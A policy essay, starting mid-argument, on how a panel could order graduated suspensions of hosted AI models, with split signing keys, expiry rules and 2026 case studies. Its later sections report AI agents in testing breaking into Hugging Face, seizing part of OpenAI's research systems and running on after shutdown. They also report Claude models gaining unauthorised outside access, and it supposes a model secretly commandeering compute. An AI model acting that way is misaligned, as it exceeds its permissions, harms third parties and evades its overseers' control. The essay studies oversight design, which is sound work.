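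A repair period would prevent another 90-minute ultimatum like the one in June, but while it lasted, patients would remain exposed to a fault that the public knew nothing about. Announcing the fault immediately would warn patients but also show attackers where to look. The agency could instead warn affected hospitals privately, and each hospital could then decide whether to turn off its own connection.

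Maldonado also wants legal protection for good-faith research and a standard system for rating jailbreaks, similar to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The scheme needs both, because a researcher who feared a lawsuit for breaking the provider's terms of service might never file, and without agreed ratings the provider and the agency would spend the first day arguing about how severe the fault was.

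### A ladder of responses

O'Brien and colleagues sort their "deployment corrections" into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. They recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for drastic ones. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list and adds that developers should set thresholds for using these measures.

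The AI Kill Switch Act, a House of Representatives bill, borrows the name for its "graduated deployment-corrections framework", but the homeland security secretary would only have to consider requiring companies to be able to carry it out. Neither the bill nor the 2023 study gives a wider group of people authority over the milder measures. The scheme below does, and it leaves the more serious measures to a panel of five.

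| Measure | Who can order it | Evidence needed | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one customer's own system | That customer | A suspicion | No limit |
| Block accounts or cap requests | The provider or the agency's duty officer | One confirmed case of misuse or a reproduced fault | 30 days |
| Disable one function | Two of the five panel members | The agency reproduces a fault that could seriously injure someone | 14 days |
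| Limit the model to approved critical users | Three of the five | Two separate teams reproduce the fault, and disabling a function would not be enough | 7 days |
| Take the model offline | Four of the five | The same, with a credible risk of many deaths or comparable damage | 3 days |

Broader suspensions need more signatures and expire sooner because each day they last causes more disruption. The signature counts are placeholders until drills provide real error rates.

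In the hospital example, two panel members could suspend the records connection in every hospital once agency staff had reproduced the researcher's result. Programmers and schools would still have access to the model.

A single off switch would be simpler to build and practise with. With a ladder of measures, officials must spend time choosing one and may choose one that is too mild. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that secretly takes over other customers' requests to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users, but the model keeps giving strange answers. The company's chief executive is asleep, so the head of the night security team shuts the model down without waiting for permission. The panel should be free to start anywhere on the ladder, and providers should authorise their night staff to go further than the agency has ordered.

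### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

Three panel members would be agency officials with fixed terms. The other two would be chosen by lot from a pool of accredited evaluators. Nobody who worked for the provider, a competitor or the petitioner, or who owned shares in any of them, could sit on the case. Members would record their own view of the test results before discussing them, so that one confident colleague did not decide the outcome for everyone. The agency would log every contact from the petitioner or another part of the government and show the provider the log, except for classified material.

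A cabinet secretary could act faster than a panel and may already have seen the relevant intelligence. But in June, this arrangement made one official responsible for both imposing the order and judging when to lift it. A panel would avoid this, but it would take some hours longer to act and its members would need security clearances.

The panel might also miss its 72-hour deadline. The law could treat this as a refusal, send the case to someone else, or pause the system for a short time. Suppose, as before, that the hospital flaw would do $40 million of harm a day, switching off the records connection costs $400,000 a day, and taking the whole model offline costs $10 million a day. A two-day pause would then cost $0.8 million for the records connection or $20 million for the whole model, and would prevent $80 million of harm if the flaw is real.

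| What is known about the report | Chance that the flaw is real | Expected harm a two-day pause prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One of a flood of baseless petitions | 0.1% | $80,000 |
| An ordinary report, untested | 2% | $1.6 million |
| A short-seller's report, confirmed by one test | 27% | about $22 million |

An ordinary untested report justifies pausing the connection automatically, but not once competitors learn to flood the agency with reports. A confirmed fault easily justifies pausing the connection, whoever reported it. Pausing the whole model in response to the short-seller's confirmed report would do only about as much good as harm, so it should never be the default.

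If the deadline passed without a successful test, the case would go to a named senior official outside the panel, who would have 24 hours to act, and the provider would have to hand over its logs. This would add a day and could overload the official. If a test had reproduced a serious fault but the panel had not voted, the affected function would pause once, for 48 hours. Treating silence as a refusal to suspend would take less work in both cases, but it would reward an agency for doing nothing.

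### Expiry, appeal and restoration

An order would expire on a set date unless the panel voted to renew it and published its reasons. To keep a restriction for more than 30 days, the agency would need independent validation and a full written determination, as in Rasser's plan. He also wants findings that the public can read even when some of the evidence is secret.

The company and any customer who had lost access could appeal to a court, which would have five days to rule and could suspend the order in the meantime. They could also ask the agency to reconsider, and the order would lapse if the agency did not reply within two days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order stays in force if the secretary does not reply. Letting an order lapse carries a serious risk, because a dangerous model could come back online if an official replied late. Still, an agency that believes a model is dangerous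 should be able to write one page of reasons in two days.

Each order would specify the test that the model has to pass before it returns. For example, evaluators who had no part in the original decision might run the dangerous prompts *n* times and require no failures. If the model fails with probability *r* on each attempt, it passes with probability

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

Setting this equal to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. After 500 clean attempts, evaluators can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.6%. If hospitals ask 100,000 such questions a day, that could still mean 600 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean attempts. These figures apply only to the prompts tested, so outside experts should also spend a fixed number of days looking for new attacks.

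A provider must be able to meet the condition. In June, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely. Once the model passed, access would return automatically within 24 hours unless the panel voted, based on new evidence, to keep the restriction. O'Brien and colleagues would set an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophe. The panel could require several bodies to approve such a return, but that can be slow. They note that AstraZeneca needed clearance from regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid-19 vaccine trials after a pause.

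### Backups and compensation

A provider that sells to hospitals, emergency services or power companies would have to agree on a backup with each of them before the model goes into use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Anthropic used an older model this way when it sent blocked requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The agency should also test the backup, in case it has the same fault as the main model. Keeping a second system ready is expensive, and staff who rarely use it will get out of practice.

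Approved critical users could keep access while others lost it, but only if the approved users' accounts were secure. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to settle refund terms in advance and to exclude safety stops from their uptime guarantees. Otherwise a provider might put a dangerous model back online to avoid breaching a contract. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation. Under the scheme, the provider would refund customers if the fault was real. If a later review found that the agency had no reasonable basis for its order, the government would cover customers' documented losses, up to a limit.

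Without compensation for a suspension, the people who order it bear none of its cost. But an agency that pays for false alarms and not for failing to stop a dangerous system will hesitate too long, so the compensation should come from general government funds, not the agency's budget.

### Who carries out the order

For a hosted model, the provider's engineers would normally carry out the order. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials need to know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive measure to halt it is, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked before they issue an order. The agency could put these questions on the order form and keep an up-to-date list of contacts at providers and cloud companies. If the provider refused, the agency would send the order to the cloud company serving the model.

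An engineer who receives a shutdown order has to know that it is genuine. The agency could sign its orders with a secret cryptographic key, and the provider's computers could check the signature. But anyone who stole the key, or any single official who misused it, could then shut down a model for all its users.

Splitting the key among the panel members would prevent this. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. If the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it, the system can use the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line, and so the key, which is its value at *x* = 0. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can cross the vertical axis anywhere. A third-degree curve would require four people, because it takes four points to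 determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number. In newer methods, called threshold signatures, the holders sign an order together without assembling the whole key.

The internet's address system already splits control among several people. At each of two secure sites in the United States, at least three of seven trusted volunteers have to be present before staff can use the key that protects the system's central directory. In 2020 a faulty safe delayed one use of the key by several days. To avoid similar delays, a system for suspending AI in an emergency would need spare key holders and equipment.

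For AI, the number of required signatures could follow the ladder, with two key holders needed to suspend a function and four to suspend the whole model. The signatures would prove that enough members had agreed, but they could not force a provider to obey, since its engineers could remove the software that checks them. Legal penalties would still be necessary, so shared keys are most useful against forged orders and rogue officials. Until the agency has tested shared keys, signed documents and a phone call to a known number would provide much of the same protection more cheaply.

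### The June 2026 order under the scheme

Amazon would have filed its report in the fast lane on Thursday 11 June, disclosing its investment in Anthropic and its own competing models. Anthropic would have received it the same day. Two teams would have repeated the test, and the panel would have had to vote by Sunday.

The teams would probably have confirmed both the bypass and Anthropic's finding that eight other models could do the same work. On that evidence, two panel members might have disabled Fable 5's cybersecurity functions while Anthropic built its new classifier, or the panel might have left the model alone. The panel would have had little reason to take either model offline. Maldonado also argues that narrower options existed, citing the arrangement that returned Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American institutions.

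Members with clearances could also have examined the National Security Agency's evidence and the suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. If the suspicion had proved correct, blocking that group's accounts would have been the obvious first step. If the agency had found something much worse, four members could have taken both models offline on Friday, though perhaps hours later than the government did.

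None of this would have helped if the Commerce Department could still send its letter, so Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to suspend a hosted model on safety grounds. Presidents of either party might resist that.

### The July 2026 break-in under the scheme

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, not deployed, but the break-in still shows what an outside victim could do.

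Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and its staff then used a language model to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. But the company could not tell who was behind the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attack, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

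Hugging Face called in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police, but neither could suspend a model that nobody had identified. It also tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Accredited defenders would therefore need approved access to hosted models at all times, especially while an order restricts cybersecurity functions.

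Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July, Saturday to Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower.

On 17 July, before either company understood the connection, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, after an internal alert at OpenAI, the two companies compared stolen login credentials and found a match. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear from OpenAI's account when.

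The form above asks for the model only "if known" because Hugging Face could not have used a petition that required one. The scheme would also need an alert for cases where the attacker is unidentified. The victim would cancel the stolen credentials, then send them to the agency along with the internet addresses involved. The agency would pass these to every large AI developer, and each would have 24 hours to search its logs and reply. However, a malicious insider at one of the companies might see the alert and destroy evidence.

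If Hugging Face had filed on Monday 13 July, OpenAI might have found the match by the 14th or 15th instead of the 20th. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have stopped agents that were still being tested from gaining control of part of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

A faster reporting rule for developers would not have done this. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report serious incidents within seven days. But OpenAI did not know until 20 July that it had anything to report about Hugging Face. Other victims may need such an alert too. After the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April.

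Suspending ChatGPT would have cut off its users without affecting the agents. OpenAI had to stop the tests themselves, and began doing so on 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but they found another copy running and stopped it on the 29th. The agency would therefore need the power to stop a test once it reaches other people's computers, and to check for itself that every copy is off.

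Hugging Face could not have filed before the attack reached it, because the earlier signs were all inside OpenAI. On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. An employee who disagreed could have used the fast lane then, two weeks before the break-in.

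## Where would shared authority fail?

An agency could follow every rule in the scheme above and still fail to prevent harm. For instance, the dangerous model might be impossible to recall, or staff might overlook the one urgent warning among 5,000 petitions.

### Models that nobody can recall

Suspending a hosted model doesn't stop people from using an open-weight model for the same purpose. Representative Ted Lieu says that his AI Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website. Maldonado argues for evaluating these models before their developers publish them.

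A suspension can even increase the harm. Suppose it would prevent harm *H* if nobody switched to another model. If a share *s* of the dangerous use moves elsewhere and does *m* times as much harm there, the suspension prevents only

*H*(1 − *sm*).

If 80% of the people misusing a hosted model for hacking move to open-weight models, where no provider blocks their requests and they do 1.5 times as much harm, *sm* is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and the suspension has increased the harm. Suspending the hospital's chatbot wouldn't have this effect, because patients who receive bad advice don't go looking for another model that gives it.

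Maldonado would prevent pointless suspensions by requiring proof that a capability is not available elsewhere. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls this an incremental-risk approach. The alternative is to restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. He sees a serious case for both approaches. Controlling a capability that is already widely available costs US companies a lot and denies a determined attacker little. But "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

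The June order would probably have failed Maldonado's test, because other models could do what Amazon had demonstrated. But the result depends on how officials describe the capability. An official who wanted to keep the order in place could cite Mythos's rarer skill at chaining vulnerabilities instead of the routine bug-finding in Amazon's report.

The rule also has a logical flaw. If five hosted models share a dangerous capability, each provider can point to the other four, so the agency can't restrict any of them, even if restricting all five would work. Hoefer adds that agencies may not know enough about the world's models to make the comparison, and that this will push them towards the broader approach, which is easier to administer.

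A narrower version of the rule would work better. The agency would repeat the petitioner's exact test on perhaps ten widely used models and treat the results as evidence about *s*, but not as decisive. If several hosted models failed, the agency would open one case against all of them. The comparison would apply only to misuse such as hacking.

The agency could also ask hosting companies to stop serving a dangerous open-weight model, since many people use these models through a host. But it couldn't suspend the copies on private computers.

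### Floods of plausible complaints

A Computer Weekly writer put the cost of having AI write and submit a council tax appeal at about 12p and one click. Checking a complaint costs far more. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

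Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In 2025 the project received a large number of AI-written reports of imaginary security flaws, and at one point he estimated that only one report in 20 or 30 was real. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that the junk then largely disappeared, but that from March onward reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them identified real vulnerabilities. The maintainers were still overloaded, now with good reports, which take longer to assess.

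Google's experience has been worse. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, another reward programme, had also paused new reports. The difference may be partly because Google was paying for valid reports and curl no longer was. People who petition to suspend a model would receive no reward, though a competitor might still profit from petitioning.

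Public bodies are under similar pressure. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases of such flooding in 11 jurisdictions. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). TNO's *When AI floods government services* describes a court and a municipality that spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on nonexistent sources. AI may not be responsible for every increase, however. British tribunals have record backlogs, but *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) treats AI's contribution as an open question.

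Fake support can also mislead officials who count messages. In June 2025 southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against fees on new gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments generated through an AI-powered advocacy platform. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment. Five replies are too few to establish how many comments were fake. It is also unclear whether the comments changed the result, because Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* describes opposition from almost 40 local governments and a threat of legal action from a US attorney. An AI agency could avoid this problem by judging petitions on their evidence, not their number of signatures.

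Limiting how many petitions each person can file could block valid ones. In June 2026, Apple capped the number of security reports each researcher could have open. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) describes a seven-person company, Bynario, that used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks. It reached the cap, which initially kept it from reporting a real flaw in screen sharing. Apple later contacted the company and fixed the flaw. Schmitz and colleagues also say that limits on the number of requests are unlikely to help when each request becomes longer and more complex. They expect governments to respond with fees and other barriers instead of more capacity, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. A $100 petition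 fee would deter an individual, such as a nurse, more than a rival AI company.

Automating the first check would be better. At one cent per run, running the prompts in each of 5,000 petitions 500 times would cost $25,000. Software could group duplicates, and the agency could publish safe summaries of its results so that later petitioners didn't ask again. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends turning private answers into shared ones. It also describes how the British Academy draws lots among applications that score above a cutoff. Drawing lots would be a fair way to order similar petitions but would work badly for urgent ones.

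These measures would remove most of the junk, but they would help less with large numbers of real faults, or with petitions based on long documents that no software can test.

### Attacks on the switch

The July 2026 Washington Examiner op-ed warned that a mandatory switch would itself endanger infrastructure. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* develops this argument, calling the switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access.

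The Clipper Chip is a weak precedent for unauthorised people exploiting built-in access. The attack that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users keep the encryption while locking the government out, whereas the article says that a flaw found that year let unauthorised people exploit the government's access. A better example comes from Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In December 2015, hackers used Ukrainian power companies' own controls to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

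Defenders of the bill can reply that AI companies can already stop their models, as the GPT-4o rollback and the June shutdown showed. DW explains that the "switch" is a company disabling or slowing its own processes on the government's order, not a physical device. An attacker who broke into the company could already disable or slow those processes.

The reply is right about the machinery, but a legal mandate would also require engineers to obey an outside order quickly, and attackers could exploit that. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read the email of US officials, including the commerce secretary. A forged suspension order might succeed in the same way. Control through chips would create a more serious risk, because whoever took over the licensing signal could stop machines without the operator's help.

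The scheme's split signing key and confirmation calls would make forgery much harder. The agency should have no direct connection to the provider's computers, so a thief with a valid key could send a false order but could not cause an outage on their own. If the provider kept its restoration tools on a separate system, it could undo a successful attack in minutes.

Extortion would be harder to prevent. Someone who found a real jailbreak could demand payment for not reporting it, and a provider facing a suspension that would cost it $5 million might prefer to pay $1 million. A provider that reports its own faults should therefore get the normal repair period, which would give it less reason to pay a blackmailer, though some providers probably still would.

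### When the stop does the harm

No published account shows that the June shutdown injured a patient, but hospitals in several countries postponed operations in July 2024 after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A data-centre shutdown could also disrupt financial markets. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, warns that trading, settlement and risk systems may share the same infrastructure.

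Backups can fail because everyone needs them at once. If a model that handles 60% of demand goes offline and all its users switch to competitors, those competitors face 2.5 times their normal load. Hospitals should therefore pay to reserve capacity with a second provider and practise switching to it. The agency could also delay a broad stop by an hour to let hospitals switch over, but only if the model would do little harm in that hour.

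In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava reports that some companies are asking AI suppliers for contract terms that let them stop a system. She advises companies to decide in advance when they would slow a system down and when they would turn it off. These terms protect a customer if a model misbehaves, but they don't help a customer who loses access to a model that works well. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, tells organisations to plan for that loss too.

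A company can't plan a backup for AI it doesn't know it is using, and Bhargava says large companies sometimes don't know when a supplier has turned on an AI function. McEachran describes a bill from September, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. The EU places a more direct obligation on financial firms, which since January 2025 have needed exit plans for technology services that support their critical functions.

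Small hospitals are the least able to afford a backup, so the government may have to subsidise theirs.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can miss a fault that harms people every day. Suppose a chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in 100,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day. About ten people a day would receive the advice, but a researcher who runs 1,000 tests would have a 1% chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the researcher would need about 300,000 tests, whereas the provider could search its logs.

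The law should therefore require less evidence to obtain logs than to suspend a model. One credible report of a lethal recommendation could be enough for the agency to demand the relevant logs, with patients' names removed. If the provider had not kept them, the agency could presume that they would have supported the petitioner. This would help the researcher, but it would also make it easy for a malicious petitioner to force a competitor to search its records.

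Classified evidence causes the opposite problem, because the government has it and the provider doesn't. Hoefer notes that officials decided the June case in private on contested facts, so outsiders could not tell whether the officials objected to a new capability or to any sensitive one. Britain has a partial remedy in some cases involving secret evidence, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see the evidence and challenge it on behalf of the excluded party. But after seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission. A special advocate might not have known to question a mistaken technical claim, even if Anthropic's engineers could have explained the error in minutes.

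Some secrecy would remain under any design. An agency could reduce the damage by letting secret evidence justify only a short suspension, which would lapse unless officials produced evidence the provider could test for itself.

### Favoured companies and foreign orders

A government may ignore petitions against companies it likes while welcoming those against its critics. In early 2026, federal agencies kept using Grok despite complaints from more than thirty groups, while the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. The complaints about Grok and Anthropic were different, so the contrast doesn't prove favouritism, but it shows why people might suspect it.

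Publishing decisions by company would help reveal bias, though it would be hard to prove from a few cases. Suppose an agency confirms five serious faults at a favoured company and five at a critic, then suspends one of the favoured company's models and four of the critic's. An impartial agency that ordered five suspensions would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Hiding the provider's name from the panel would be a better safeguard, although experts can often recognise a model from its answers. The government would still choose the agency's officials and set its budget, and it could underfund the agency without interfering in individual cases.

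Several countries may also want control over the same service. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that members of the House of Lords wanted a kill switch for powerful AI used in Britain. Hale reported that the government rejected the idea, partly on the grounds that American companies would build the most powerful systems anyway.

Shared authority could fail when governments disagree about whether to suspend a system. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then got a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States. An AI provider could face the same kind of conflict if the European Commission wanted a model offline everywhere and the US government ordered the provider to keep serving American hospitals.

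The simplest rule is for each country's order to apply only to users in that country, with agencies sharing their test results so that others can act quickly. If orders applied worldwide, one mistaken agency could shut down a model for everyone, a cross-border version of the unilateralist's curse. But users can evade a national order by disguising their location, and a provider may withdraw a model everywhere rather than defend it country by country, as Waymo did with freeway driving.

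Only the United States can easily force an American company to stop a model worldwide. CyberScoop warns that a US kill-switch law would reinforce European fears of such shutdowns, and says Europe is already developing alternatives. Letting foreign hospitals appeal a US order would make the arrangement fairer, but an American court would still decide.

### Incidents that unfold in minutes

In the earlier example of 20 holders, the first signature arrived after an average of 1.2 hours and the third after 3.8 hours. An automated attack that starts with one computer and doubles every ten minutes would have reached about 150 computers by the first signature. By the third, it could in theory have reached about seven million.

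Even people with full control of a system may not stop it in time. In August 2012 faulty software cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Its engineers made matters worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

An automatic limit can keep an incident small while people work out what is happening. If each account could contact only ten new outside computers an hour, a rogue agent using one account could reach at most 38 in 3.8 hours. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could still reach 38,000, so the provider would also need a limit on total traffic. Neither limit would help once the attack could spread without the model.

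Automatic limits also make mistakes. A monitor that wrongly flags one session in a million will flag 50 harmless sessions a day if the provider handles 50 million. Pausing those sessions is a nuisance, but taking the whole model offline after every flag would make the service useless. Limits can interact badly too. On 24 August 2015, automatic rules halted trading 1,278 times in 471 US stocks and funds, which made some of the funds harder to value.

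A monitor will also miss things, as Anthropic's did in its tests, and an attacker who knows a limit can stay just below it. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, therefore prefers containment, which usually means restricting in advance what a system can reach. Containment is sensible, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were supposed to be isolated, so a provider also needs a way to stop a system.

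The panel should authorize pauses for fast incidents in advance. It could approve a short list of conditions under which a provider's software must pause a session or a function, then review each pause within a day. People would still have to approve taking a whole model offline, except perhaps when an attack was spreading through the provider's own systems. The panel could not write conditions for an incident that nobody had imagined, so the provider's night staff would have to handle it alone.

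### Which failures design can reduce

Design can do the most to prevent attacks on the switch that suspends a system, because shared keys and confirmation calls are cheap and companies already have most of the machinery that makes such attacks dangerous. It can do less about people's dependence on the system. Tested backups reduce the harm from a suspension, but someone has to pay for them. Design can do less still about a flood of petitions to suspend. Automated tests can dismiss the baseless ones, but if AI keeps finding more real faults, the people who have to judge and repair them will become the bottleneck.

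Fast incidents rank fourth because automatic limits can greatly reduce the damage from a sudden attack, though they also encourage attackers to work slowly or spread their activity across many accounts. Secrecy ranks fifth because a special advocate or a short expiry date limits the abuse of hidden evidence without revealing it to outsiders.

Designs for shared authority tend to replace one problem with another. An independent panel takes the decision away from a cabinet secretary but gives more power to whoever appoints the panel. Territorial orders, which apply only within the country that issues them, prevent one country from controlling everyone's access but leave a dangerous model running elsewhere. Shared authority would also fail for open-weight models. Once enough people have copies of one, no group of authorities can suspend it, and stricter rules for hosted models may give people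 another reason to use it.
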